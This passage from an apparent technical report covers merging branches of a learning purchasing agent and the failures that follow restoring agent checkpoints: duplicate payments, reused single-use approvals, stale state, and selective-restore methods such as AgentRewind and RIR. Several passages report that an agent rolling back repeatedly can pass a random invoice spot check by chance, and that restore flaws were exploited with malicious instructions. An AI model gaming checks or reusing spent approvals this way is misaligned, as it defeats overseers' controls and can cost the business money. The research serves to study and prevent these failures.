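On the second weight, averaging and task arithmetic leave almost nothing of either update. TIES keeps all of branch A's change and none of branch B's, so the merged version raises a weight that branch B had lowered as it learned. With only two branches, no majority can decide the direction, so TIES keeps the larger change, whether it carries knowledge or the fault.

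The trimming step does surprisingly little harm. Crisostomi reports that in the original TIES experiments, discarding up to 80% of the changes caused no statistically significant loss. A related method, DARE, drops 90% to 99% of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. DARE relies on the changes being small, and it fails after substantial further pretraining. This fits the finance study, where a combination of DARE and TIES did worst. When Ueda and colleagues used it to merge all three specialists, the merged model scored 24.86, no better than the original Llama model. An agent that has learned for a long time may resemble those specialists more than the lightly trained models for which DARE works.

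### Why a common ancestor matters

Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task equally well, yet averaging their weights may not produce a working network. Their internal units may do the same jobs in a different order, so averaging combines unrelated weights. Some methods rearrange one network's units to match another's, but versions of one agent don't need them because they inherit the same arrangement.

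Researchers test for compatibility by drawing a straight line between two versions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t from 0 to 1

If the error stays low at every point on the line, the versions have linear mode connectivity, and their average will probably work. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that fine-tuned models typically have this property because they share much of their training. The purchasing agent's versions share nearly all of theirs. The blends of an old version with its descendant also lie on such a line, which is one reason intermediate values of λ can give a working model.

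### Longer training and worse merges

A version that performs better on its own task can produce a worse model when merged with others. Horoi and colleagues trained eight copies of the same image-recognition model, each on a different task, such as identifying cars, traffic signs or house numbers, and merged them after different amounts of training. They repeated the experiment with T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, on seven tasks that included question answering and recognising paraphrases. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

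| | After 256 steps | After 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image specialists, each on its own task | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Merged by TIES | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Language specialists, each on its own task | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| Merged by TIES | 75.7 | 72.2 |

With longer training, the specialists improved while most of the merged models got worse. DARE lost three points on the image tasks. Three newer methods, which compare the main directions of change in each layer, reached about 84% on those tasks and lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Training length could matter more than the merging method. On the language tasks, task arithmetic with briefly trained specialists beat TIES with fully trained ones. Task arithmetic showed the same pattern in language models with up to three billion parameters.

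Plain averaging was the only method whose accuracy never fell noticeably with longer training, but at about 65% on both sets of tasks, it was well below the other methods. Its accuracy likely held up because an average of eight models includes only an eighth of each update, and the larger changes from longer training partly make up for this dilution.

The damage was greatest for models trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters, as Sheikh's were. When these models were merged with TIES, the score on the image tasks fell from 66.9% at 128 training steps to 50.7% at 2,048, although the specialists themselves had improved by about one point.

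Horoi and colleagues trace the problem to difficult examples. They scored each training example early on, by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the right answer. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining error, so later training went mostly into them. To find out whether the model was memorising these examples, the researchers trained 40 models per image task and left out a different selection of examples each time. The memorisation score for an example x is

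mem(x) = average confidence in the right answer when x was in the training data − average confidence when it was not

The score never rose above 0.01 for easy examples, but for hard ones it rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048. The hardest 30% of examples also made up more than half of those that the specialists had classified correctly but the merged models got wrong. Learning an unusual example requires weight changes specific to that example, and these are the most likely to conflict with another model's changes.

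The merged models did worse when the researchers left even the hardest 1% of examples out of training, so some memorisation is useful. Stopping training earlier worked better. On the language tasks, specialists whose training stopped once their accuracy levelled off, after 269 steps on average, gave a merged accuracy of 77.0% with TIES, almost five points more than fully trained ones.

Much of what the purchasing agent learns consists of odd cases, such as the column marked "width" that holds the board's thickness. Horoi's results suggest that a merge would preserve the agent's general forecasting skill better than facts like this one. Horoi and colleagues also recommend publishing a checkpoint from when accuracy starts to level off, because it may merge better than the final one. For the same reason, an old backup from the middle of a branch's history might merge better than the branch's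 latest version.

Horoi and colleagues varied the number of training steps on fixed sets of examples, so their models are an imperfect comparison for an agent that meets new contracts every day. Such an agent may train for just as long without repeating the same material as often. Its age alone is therefore a weak guide to how well it will merge. Sheikh's experiments support this, since the fragile model was the one that had trained repeatedly on a few solutions.

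Too little training also lowers merged accuracy. In *CABS+*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose from 80.1% after one pass through the training data to 81.3% after three, then fell to 80.5% after ten. The differences are only about a point. The best number of passes depends on the task, so an operator would have to find it by testing.

### Why closeness to the ancestor helps

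Crisostomi offers a mathematical reason why briefly trained versions merge well. Let L_A and L_B be the errors of the model on the material of branches A and B. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which an error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way by a step of size η. If each branch takes one step, using all its material at once, then

τ_A = −η∇L_A(θ_old) and τ_B = −η∇L_B(θ_old)

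Adding both to the ancestor with a factor α gives

θ_old + α(τ_A + τ_B) = θ_old − αη[∇L_A(θ_old) + ∇L_B(θ_old)]

Merging the branches after one training step gives the same result as training a single agent for one step on both sets of material together.

From the second step on, each branch computes its gradient at a point that a jointly trained agent would never have visited. For k steps, Crisostomi shows that

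merged version = jointly trained version + η²C + smaller terms

C measures how much the gradients change during training because the error surface is curved. For each branch, it is a sum of k(k − 1)/2 terms after k steps, or one term after two steps and 45 after ten. Some terms may cancel, but the possible error grows much faster than the number of steps.

The proof only covers training in which every step uses all the data and has the same size, while real training uses small random batches and adjusts its steps. In Crisostomi's experiments on image tasks, though, models merged after a single pass through their data performed about as well as models merged after full training. The direction of the updates also changed gradually. The total update after one pass had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the total update after two passes, and above 0.6 with the total update after ten (1 means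 identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

This suggests merging early and often. Crisostomi describes a procedure that alternates short periods of training with merges, so that each period starts from a new common ancestor. The two factories could merge their agents every week, so that the agents would never differ by more than a week of separate learning. This is no longer possible for a branch that has run alone for a year, so merging is another remedy that works better with a regularly renewed series of copies than with a single old one. But weekly merges would also spread an undiscovered fault to both factories within a week.

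### Which knowledge survives

The size of an update is a poor predictor of how well it will merge. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this with individual facts. They started with 1,931 quiz questions and removed the 1,107 that a three-billion-parameter Llama model could already answer. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate update on a relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of these updates led to the right answer. They then merged each successful update with many random groups of others and recorded how often the merged model still answered that update's question correctly.

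Some facts survived nearly every merge and others almost none. The best predictor was how close the original model had been to the right answer:

gap = probability of its favourite answer − probability of the right answer

Facts with a small gap survived more often. The size of the weight change had almost no correlation with survival (0.10, where 1 is perfect). Similarly, in a second test with 81 updates for whole tasks, tasks that the original model already did fairly well lost less in a merge. Only the least mergeable group stood out for its size, with updates about twice as large as the average of the others. A fact that merged well did so regardless of which updates it was merged with.

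For the purchasing agent, this means that the later learning most worth rescuing is also the most likely to be lost. The old copy could probably have guessed that oak orders rise before the holidays, so that knowledge might well survive, but it had no way to guess that the client's stock database would move to a new interface. Rahamim and colleagues suggest giving more weight in the merge to updates for tasks that the original model did badly. In a small trial with four tasks, this preserved more of the gains on the two weak tasks, with little or no loss on the others. Before merging, an operator could test the old copy on each kind of new material to see which learning needs the extra weight.

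Distance mattered more clearly in experiments by Ueda and colleagues, where merged models gained more over the average of their parents when the parents' weights were closer together. But distance did not predict whether a merged model would beat its better parent. An operator needs the merged model to do so, since they could otherwise skip the merge and use that parent. At the largest distances, scores often dropped sharply.

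The two studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of distance. Each of Rahamim's quiz updates changed part of a single layer, while Ueda's models had gone through extensive further training in different fields. Distance might matter little until it becomes very large. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of subject matter in Ueda's study, which used only three specialist models.

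Liu and colleagues directly varied how similar the tasks were. They measured success as the percentage by which the merged model's average score was above or below that of the separate specialists.

| Merged pair | Change against the specialists |
|---|---|
| Two tests of whether sentences or questions mean the same | +0.7% |
| Film reviews and business reviews | +0.4% |
| Sentiment and logical inference | −0.3% |
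| Film reviews and financial news | −7.3% |
| Following instructions and school mathematics | −14.1% |

Two branches of one purchasing agent do the same work on similar documents, so they are more like the pairs at the top. That is encouraging for merging shared skills such as reading contracts, though each pair is a single example.

### Larger and better-trained models

Some of the worse results come from small or old models. Yifei He and colleagues trained specialists in mathematics, coding, languages, following instructions and safety from eight versions of Llama and Gemma, then compared eight methods of merging them. They divided each merged model's score by the specialist's score on the same task. The best methods retained about 80% of the specialists' performance in models with two and three billion parameters, and consistently retained more than 90% in models with eight and nine billion.

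Models that had already learned to follow instructions before the specialists split off also retained more than 90%. He and colleagues suggest that this extra shared training keeps the specialists closer together. A longer shared history may therefore make branches easier to merge, although long separate training makes merging harder. An agent that has learned for years and then splits for three weeks would benefit from this.

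Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect of size. Their merged models scored 1.1% below the separate specialists at seven billion parameters, 0.1% below at 13 billion and 1.3% above at 70 billion. Larger networks appear to have more room to store different skills in different places. Today's leading models are probably larger than any of these, so merging may harm their performance less than the older results suggest.

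A figure such as 90% can overstate what a merge preserves, because the shared ancestor already had some of the ability. Suppose the ancestor scores 70 on a test, the specialist 80 and the merged model 76. The merged model has 95% of the specialist's score but only 60% of the 10 points the specialist gained. The 60% figure is the relevant one for a rollback, because the restored version already scores 70.

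Large losses are also possible when the models' skills are very different. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, merged a mathematics model with one trained to act as an agent in tasks such as online shopping. Both had seven billion parameters and the same Llama 2 architecture. Their method searched through many merges for the best one. The merged model scored 86.8 on shopping, compared with 88.9 for the agent model, but only 40.2 on mathematics, compared with 74.2 for the mathematics model. They warn that merging becomes impractical once models have moved far from their common base.

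Relearning from data is an alternative to merging. In He's experiments, a model trained on all five tasks together generally did better on those tasks than the merged models, although it forgot more of the ancestor's general knowledge. An operator with a good experience log would therefore often do better to retrain. Merging is more attractive if the log is missing or private, or if the branches learned by methods that are hard to combine. However, trying out different merging factors can take longer than the merge itself.

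### When the branches disagree

Nearly all these experiments merge models that specialize in different subjects. A model trained in mathematics and one trained in Japanese seldom contradict each other, but two branches of a purchasing agent may learn incompatible things about the same supplier. The branches' similarity helps them share skills but also makes such conflicts more likely.

Suppose the branch at one factory learned that a sawmill delivers in five days. A month later, after the sawmill had sold a lorry, the other branch learned that delivery takes nine. Nine is correct because it is more recent, but nothing in the weights marks it as recent. If the weights are averaged, the merged agent might give either figure, depending on how someone words the question, or neither, but it would not answer "five days until March, nine since". TIES would favour whichever branch had changed the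 relevant weights more, perhaps only because that branch had ordered from the sawmill more often. Written memories are easier to combine in this respect, since each note can include a date and a source.

Promises cause a different kind of conflict. If one branch promised to buy all its oak from one sawmill and the other promised the same to a competitor, both agreements remain in force after the merge. The furniture maker may be unable to keep both, even if the merged agent remembers them perfectly. The operator would have to compare the two branches' ledgers to find the conflict, ideally before the merged agent places its first order, and then renegotiate with at least one sawmill.

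## Tests of what language-model agents repeat or misjudge after a rollback

Merging is useful only for agents that learn by updating their weights. Many language-model agents have weights that never change, so a rollback returns only their conversations, notes and files to an earlier point. In 2026, several researchers tested what these agents and the software that runs them do after a restore or an interrupted action.

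### Three levels of saved state

*Safe to Resume?* examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them by how much of the agent they cover.

A checkpoint of a conversation or workflow holds the messages, intermediate results and remaining steps. LangGraph, a framework for building agents out of linked steps, uses checkpoints of this kind. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that every step after the checkpoint runs again, including model calls and requests to other services, and that the results may differ. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers a similar range. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the undone requests stay in a log for later inspection but are no longer given to the model, and developers have to restore any external systems themselves. Google also advises against rewinding a session that is in use, because the function updates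 the agent's state, files and log separately.

Coding agents usually save project files as well. Anthropic's Claude Code saves a copy before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code does not undo changes the agent made through shell commands or, normally, edits from other sessions running at the same time. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, leaves files larger than 10 MB out of its saved copies. Its rollback restores the project files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

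The broadest checkpoints cover a whole machine. E2B, which runs isolated virtual machines for agents, can save a machine's files, memory and running programs, although saving breaks any live connections. E2B's *Filesystem only snapshots* describes a lighter mode in which the machine restarts from its disk and loses whatever was in memory. One snapshot can start many machines. If the furniture maker saved the purchasing agent just before it placed an order and then started three copies, all three might place the order.

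### A restored past in the present world

*Safe to Resume?* treats an agent as a set of parts that change separately, such as its conversation, its project folder and its running programs. Let sᵢ(t) be the state of part i at time t, K the set of parts that the checkpoint covers, and W(t) the outside world. If the operator saves at time c and rolls back at time r, the agent resumes from

sᵢ(c) for the parts in K, ρⱼ for every other part, and W(r)

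Here ρⱼ is whatever state an uncovered part is in. A program that kept running is in its latest state, while one that crashed may have restarted from scratch. The resumed agent can therefore combine states that date from different times and may never have existed together in an uninterrupted run. The paper identifies five ways this can go wrong, adapted here to the purchasing agent.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
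|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint omits a part of the agent, which is now newer or older than the rest | The agent's notes mark a price list as checked, but the list has reverted to an unchecked draft |
| Inconsistent saved parts | The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation records that a corrected order form passed its test, but the saved form predates the correction |
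| Changed outside conditions | Something the agent relied on has changed since the save | The agent sends prices to a buyer who has left the company |
| Differing replay | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | A random spot check found a bad invoice the first time and misses it the second time |
| Forgotten external effect | An action still has its effect, but the agent has lost its record of it | The agent opens a second account with a supplier and leaves the first one open |

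Differences between the replay and the original run cause more trouble when the agent rolls back repeatedly. If it rolls back every time a spot check of invoices fails, it will eventually draw a sample with no bad invoices and pass the check.

### Failure rates in 1,735 runs

The researchers gave 347 tasks to each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Of the tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work such as configuring software, and 106 came from AgentBench, which covers operating systems, databases and a simulated household. Every agent used the same language model, DeepSeek-v4.

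After each run, the researchers picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the system's own tools and repeated the later steps where necessary. They repeated those steps three times to test for differing replay. Analysis agents flagged possible failures from the record of the run, and the restore confirmed or ruled them out. The researchers inspected every run by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 99.5% of the time. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure.

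| System and level | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved parts | Changed outside conditions | Differing replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (workflow) | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI (workflow) | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes (files) | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline (files) | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B (machine) | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
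| All 1,735 runs | 1,166 (67.2%) | 489 (28.2%) | 198 (11.4%) | 1,174 (67.7%) | 40 (2.3%) |

Saving the whole machine eliminated both internal failures. Inconsistent parts appeared only in Hermes and Cline, whose files and conversations can return to different points. The numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems because the systems saved at different moments. CrewAI, for example, had a zero for changed outside conditions because its checkpoints dated from before the agent had relied on anything outside.

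These rates include any mismatch that could have changed the task's outcome, whether or not it did. Many of the differing replays may have completed the task just as well by another route. However, when the researchers tried to exploit 30 of the confirmed failures by giving the agent malicious instructions, they succeeded every time.

The 2.3% for forgotten external effects is low because of the choice of tasks. Most involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few required a lasting action through an outside service, such as a payment, that the agent could later forget. The purchasing agent constantly pays invoices, places orders and writes to suppliers, so this figure is of almost no use to its operator.

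In these runs, the agents also habitually used expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, which makes old checkpoints harder to use. The researchers counted 1,357 of these expressions in the agents' records, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the purchasing agent's notes mention "the current price of oak", a restored version may apply the phrase to a price that has since changed. The researchers recommend recording the actual value, date or version instead.

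### Recording an action before or after doing it

Forgotten effects raise the output commit problem again, because an agent must either act first or record the action first. *Safe to Resume?* tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. The researchers interrupted every workflow between the two steps, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

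When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery failed in 90 of the 96 cases, usually because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery failed in 93, usually because it skipped an action it had never taken. The results were similar for payments, messages and resources.

Because the fault always occurred at the worst possible moment, these rates do not indicate how often either order would fail in practice. They do show that neither order is safe, but an operator can choose the one whose failure does less harm. A supplier will hardly mind getting the same delivery reminder twice, so the purchasing agent can send it and then record it. Paying twice for the same timber costs more, so it is safer to record the payment first and check with the bank if anything interrupts it.

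In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of wrong record harms an agent's later work. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stopped agents on 65 tasks just after each had changed a database. They independently varied whether the database contained the change and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the tasks.

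| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

A record of a change that never happened therefore lowered task success by 17 percentage points, and a record that wrongly listed a real change as failed lowered it by about 10. By this measure, recording an action before taking it is the more harmful order. But a task can count as successful even if the agent made the same change twice. On tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of cases when the record wrongly reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success. For GPT-5.5, the effect of the record on repeated requests was unclear. The false failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, whereas an agent restored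 from before the action would have no record of it.

### Duplicate payments and reused approvals

Many services use an idempotency key, a reference number that the client attaches to each request, to avoid processing the same request twice. The service ignores a second request with the same number. This works if the client sends the same number when it repeats a request, as an ordinary program usually does.

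Zheng and colleagues tested whether a restored language-model agent repeats a transfer it has already made. They ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and connected it to a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The checkpoint came just before the transfer. In all ten trials, the restored agent made the transfer again, and the bank accepted it as new. In ten control trials without a restore, the agent never made the transfer twice.

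The bank's check worked as designed. The agent had made up a reference number for the first payment, but the rollback erased it, so the agent made up another when it came to the payment again. The bank's records would look normal too, because each payment has its own valid number.

The experiment had only ten trials, all with one model and one kind of payment. All ten produced a duplicate, which is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 100%. The explanation is still convincing, because any agent that generates random reference numbers and then forgets them will have this problem.

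For a similar reason, a rollback can let an agent use a single-use approval twice. Suppose a manager approves one large timber order, the purchasing agent places it, and the operator then restores a copy from just after the approval. The agent has the approval again but no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues found that a simulated service accepted such an approval both times they tried it, because the service checked only that the approval was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt, because the list was outside the agent's recovery boundary.

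Duplicates can occur even without a language model's unpredictable wording. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, replaced the model with fixed scripts and tested the save and restore functions of five agent frameworks. LangGraph repeated a completed step after a sudden crash, even though it had saved the step's result. CrewAI also repeated a completed step, contrary to its documentation. It had rebuilt its internal count from the beginning, so the final total was correct and only a separate log of effects revealed the duplicate. A third framework, pydantic-graph, repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't resume.

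Khan also tested how LangGraph handles human approvals. If a person approved an action, then returned to the same checkpoint and refused it, the software saved the refusal but acted on the earlier approval. This happened in all 40 runs with each of two Claude models, and in the scripted tests. When 16 processes tried to resume the same pending approval at once, the approved action ran 16 times in all ten repetitions.

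Most of these defects look fixable. DBOS, a system that records the result of each step and reads it back during recovery, passed all of Khan's tests, though it took roughly three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval. Better recovery software would stop completed steps from running again after a crash, but it would not help if the operator deliberately restored a copy from before the payment.

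### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action outside the recovery boundary. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. It would ignore details that vary by chance, such as reference numbers and times, and look at those that reflect intent, such as the recipient and the amount. The result would determine what happens next:

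1. If the new request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without acting again. This is a replay.
2. If the request differs, for example because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch, or fork.
3. If the request relies on an approval that the agent has already used, ACRFence warns the agent before the request goes out.

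If the purchasing agent tried to pay the sawmill again, it would get the original receipt. It could still choose a different sawmill, but only after seeing that it had already ordered from the first.

Zheng and colleagues did not build or test ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one. The model would also need to distinguish an accidental repeat from a deliberate one, since the furniture maker may want two identical loads of oak.

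A rule that matches requests by content can miss harmful actions and catch necessary ones. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) checked such a rule against 30 cases in which AppWorld agents had done harm while recovering from an error. Depending on how strictly the rule compared details, it would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them. In 30 cases from the wider sample, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart that the agent had emptied. A language model that understood the task might do better than this rule, but nobody has shown that it would.

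### Keys and records kept outside the agent

A more established way to prevent duplicates is for services to accept idempotency keys, which are reference numbers that let a service recognize a repeated request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 trials with six simulated services, whose replies sometimes got lost or arrived late. When every service accepted these keys for every action, agents used them in 98% of trials, and the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

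Li's agents kept their memory throughout, so they could reuse a key. Zheng's restored agent could not, which is probably why the same protection failed completely. But memory alone may not be enough for weaker models. In a 17-case pilot, Trofimov and Novikov found that a 20-billion-parameter model often gave a repeated action a new identifier even though it still had its history. It is therefore safer for software outside the agent to assign the keys and keep them in the ledger of commitments.

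A restored agent could also check with the supplier before ordering. In Li's tests, the strongest models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of trials when a check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% of trials when the first request was still on its way.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. If the purchasing agent gets no reply to an order, either the order was lost or it will reach the sawmill after δ hours. Until it arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that is guaranteed to complete a lost order must resend it within some time T. If δ is greater than T + λ, where λ is the time a new order takes to appear in the sawmill's system, the agent will also resend an order that is merely late. It can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, Δ, and waits Δ + λ hours before checking.

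Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a combination of external mechanisms: a lasting record of actions, keys that the target service recognises, and a procedure that queries the service after a crash to find out what happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the complete system never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler systems did so 117 times. Without the queries, the system still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine after any of 100 crashes whether the action had succeeded. A restored purchasing agent using this reduced system would avoid paying twice but could not determine whether the original payment had gone through.

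The complete system processed actions at about a seventh of the simplest system's rate. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when its record-keeping failed. Xu fed every system the same recorded requests, and the software, not the model, assigned the identifiers. The results therefore support storing identifiers outside the agent, but they do not show what would happen if a restored agent worded its requests differently.

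### How often this would happen in ordinary use

Researchers caused nearly all of these failures deliberately by choosing when to interrupt or restore the agent. Their tests show that the failures occur in working software, some of them almost every time the conditions are right, but not how often those conditions arise in a company's daily work.

Trofimov and Novikov come closest to measuring how often an agent's recovery does harm after a failure that nobody deliberately caused. They searched 13,988 recorded AppWorld runs for code that had failed by itself after it might already have changed something, and found 1,897 cases. Among 143 sampled cases in which they could confirm the change and judge the outcome, the agent's recovery did harm in 30. The rate is 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%) after adjusting for how they drew the sample. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries produced duplicates,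 and the rest involved deletions or wrong actions, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the agents had repaired the harm by the end of the run.

Nobody had rolled these agents back, so they still remembered their first attempt. An agent without that memory might do worse. But nearly all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping app, and only nine of the 200 cases sampled involved models from 2026, so current models might do better.

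To estimate duplicates in ordinary use, an operator would need three numbers:

duplicates per month = rollbacks per month × lasting actions since the checkpoint × chance of repeating each one

The experiments provide evidence only about how likely an agent is to repeat a payment after a rollback. If a purchasing agent has one rollback a month and makes six payments in the period it loses, a 4% chance of repeating each payment means about one duplicate every four months. A 100% chance means six duplicates a month.

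Changed outside conditions should become more common as a checkpoint ages, but no study has measured this over months. *Safe to Resume?* restored checkpoints from earlier in the same task. A simple model suggests how much that could matter. If the agent relies on n outside facts, each of which stays true for L hours on average and changes at random, then after a hours

chance that at least one has changed = 1 − e^(−na/L)

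Suppose the purchasing agent relies on 20 such facts, including prices, contacts and delivery times, and each stays correct for 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) on average. The chance that at least one is out of date is 1% for a copy that is an hour old, 70% for one that is five days old and over 99% for one that is three weeks old.

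## Experiments that restore the past state but keep the lessons

An agent restored to an earlier state also forgets why it was restored, so it may repeat the mistake that prompted the rollback. A selective restore can prevent this if it keeps what the agent has learned since that earlier state. In the running case, the operator would restore the purchasing agent's weights from three weeks ago but keep its notes on the stock database and its ledger of commitments.

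In 2026, three research groups tested systems that restore part of an agent's state. All three used language models with fixed weights.

### The procedure

A selective restore takes four steps:

1. Find the last sound point. The agent or its operator works out when the trouble began and picks a checkpoint from before then.
2. Choose what to restore. Everything that the fault has changed should go back, if the checkpoint covers it.
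3. Filter what to keep. Usually the model itself extracts useful lessons from the period that the restore will erase.
4. Resume. The restored version reads the lessons before it does anything else.

Going back too far wastes good work, while not going back far enough leaves the cause of the failure in place. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, turn this into a rule. If the failure probably began somewhere between checkpoints l and u, then

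restore point = the latest checkpoint from l to u at which the cause of the failure is absent

The agent can only apply this rule approximately, because it has to guess the cause. In their system, a language model first narrows the range of checkpoints, then compares short summaries of those that remain.

The filter has to separate lessons from claims about the present. Suppose that on Tuesday the purchasing agent learned that a warehouse closes at noon, and also saved a new price list in its orders folder. If the operator returns the agent's files to Monday's state, the closing time is still correct, but a note that the price list is in the folder is now false, because the restore removed the list.

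### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to agents that do engineering work on a computer. The software saves the conversation and the project folder each time the model makes a decision. When an agent judges that it is stuck, it can list up to 80 earlier points, choose one and write a note about what went wrong and what to try instead. The software then restores the conversation and the folder to that point and adds the notes from all earlier attempts. It reads the steps before that point from a log, so they don't run again.

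The researchers tested it on 82 assignments, each with five to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When an agent submitted its work, a program described only the first requirement the work failed to meet. A run ended when the agent met all the requirements, or when five submissions in a row failed at the same one. The table gives the share of assignments completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
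|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Returning to an intermediate state can work better than continuing or restarting, as in one task where GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and then generate a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. The agent had trouble with the catalogue under every strategy. When it continued, it had already overwritten the six files by using a wrong setting and could not recreate them exactly. When it restarted, it recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it never produced a complete result in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the state just before it generated the catalogue, kept its repairs, avoided the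 wrong setting and met all ten requirements.

AgentRewind's lead over restarting is less certain than its lead over continuing. With the smaller model, the difference in completed assignments could be due to chance. Part of the gain may also come from better notes, because AgentRewind's agent wrote its own, while the restarted agent got a file compiled from the checking program's output.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and gave identical copies of each to an agent that could rewind and one that could not. The agent that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for the other. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%.

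The researchers set no limit on time, steps or rewinds, and they do not report how much time or computation the extra attempts behind these gains took. AgentRewind restores only the project folder, so it does not undo the effects of requests to outside services.

### Rollback-induced reflection

Rollback-induced reflection (RIR), the method that Yu and colleagues tested, puts tighter limits on what the agent may keep. Its memory holds the task's objective, reusable facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. The milestones are treated only as history, and the memory excludes any claim about the agent's current state.

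RIR also takes the decision to go back out of the agent's hands. The agent can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether one takes place. The reviewer also checks progress on a schedule, in case the agent has not noticed that it is stuck. After each check that lets the agent continue, the reviewer gives the situation an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next check follows after

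L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min) steps

With the default limits of four and eight steps, an urgent case gets another review after four steps and a calm one after eight.

Yu and colleagues compared RIR with five other methods on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. Its average success rate was 47.0% with the weakest of three models and 76.5% with the strongest. It beat the best of the other methods by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It lost one of the nine comparisons, on general questions with the strongest model, to Reflexion, a method that keeps written lessons but does not restore earlier states. The researchers attribute this partly to a limit of 24 steps, which left few steps for a new attempt after a rollback.

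On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, RIR averaged 0.92 rollbacks and 42 steps per task, and made about ten extra calls to the model for reviews and related work. GA-Rollback, a competing method, rolled back about three times per task. With the same model, its average success rate across the three benchmarks was 47.7%, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary agent with no recovery method, so frequent rollback can be worse than none.

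### What the kept memory contributes

Both groups removed parts of their systems one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives success rates for AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 on the engineering assignments and for RIR with DeepSeek-V3 on the science tasks.

| Version | AgentRewind | RIR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rollback | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| State restored, no lessons kept | 51.2% | 69.4% |
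| Lessons kept, nothing restored | not tested | 70.5% |
| Lessons kept, conversation restored, files not | 43.9% | not tested |
| Lessons kept, files restored, conversation not | 65.9% | not tested |
| Complete system | 87.8% | 76.8% |

Keeping lessons added 36.6 points to AgentRewind and 7.4 points to RIR. Without them, AgentRewind did worse than an agent that never went back, probably because the researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word. If such a model returns to the same conversation without the lessons, it will tend to make the same decision again. It has also lost the feedback about what was wrong. An agent that makes more random choices might gain less from the lessons.

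The smaller gain for RIR is also less certain. When only the timing of the reviews changed, the success rate ranged from 69.0% to 76.8%, so timing mattered about as much as memory.

The version of AgentRewind that restored the conversation but not the files scored lowest. Its agent had a note about the failed attempt, but its conversation described an earlier state of the folder than the one it was working in. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position after any rollback, because its suppliers would not be rolled back with it. A short note about what went wrong may not be enough, and the agent would also need an account of what has changed around it. The ledger provides that only for the agent's commitments.

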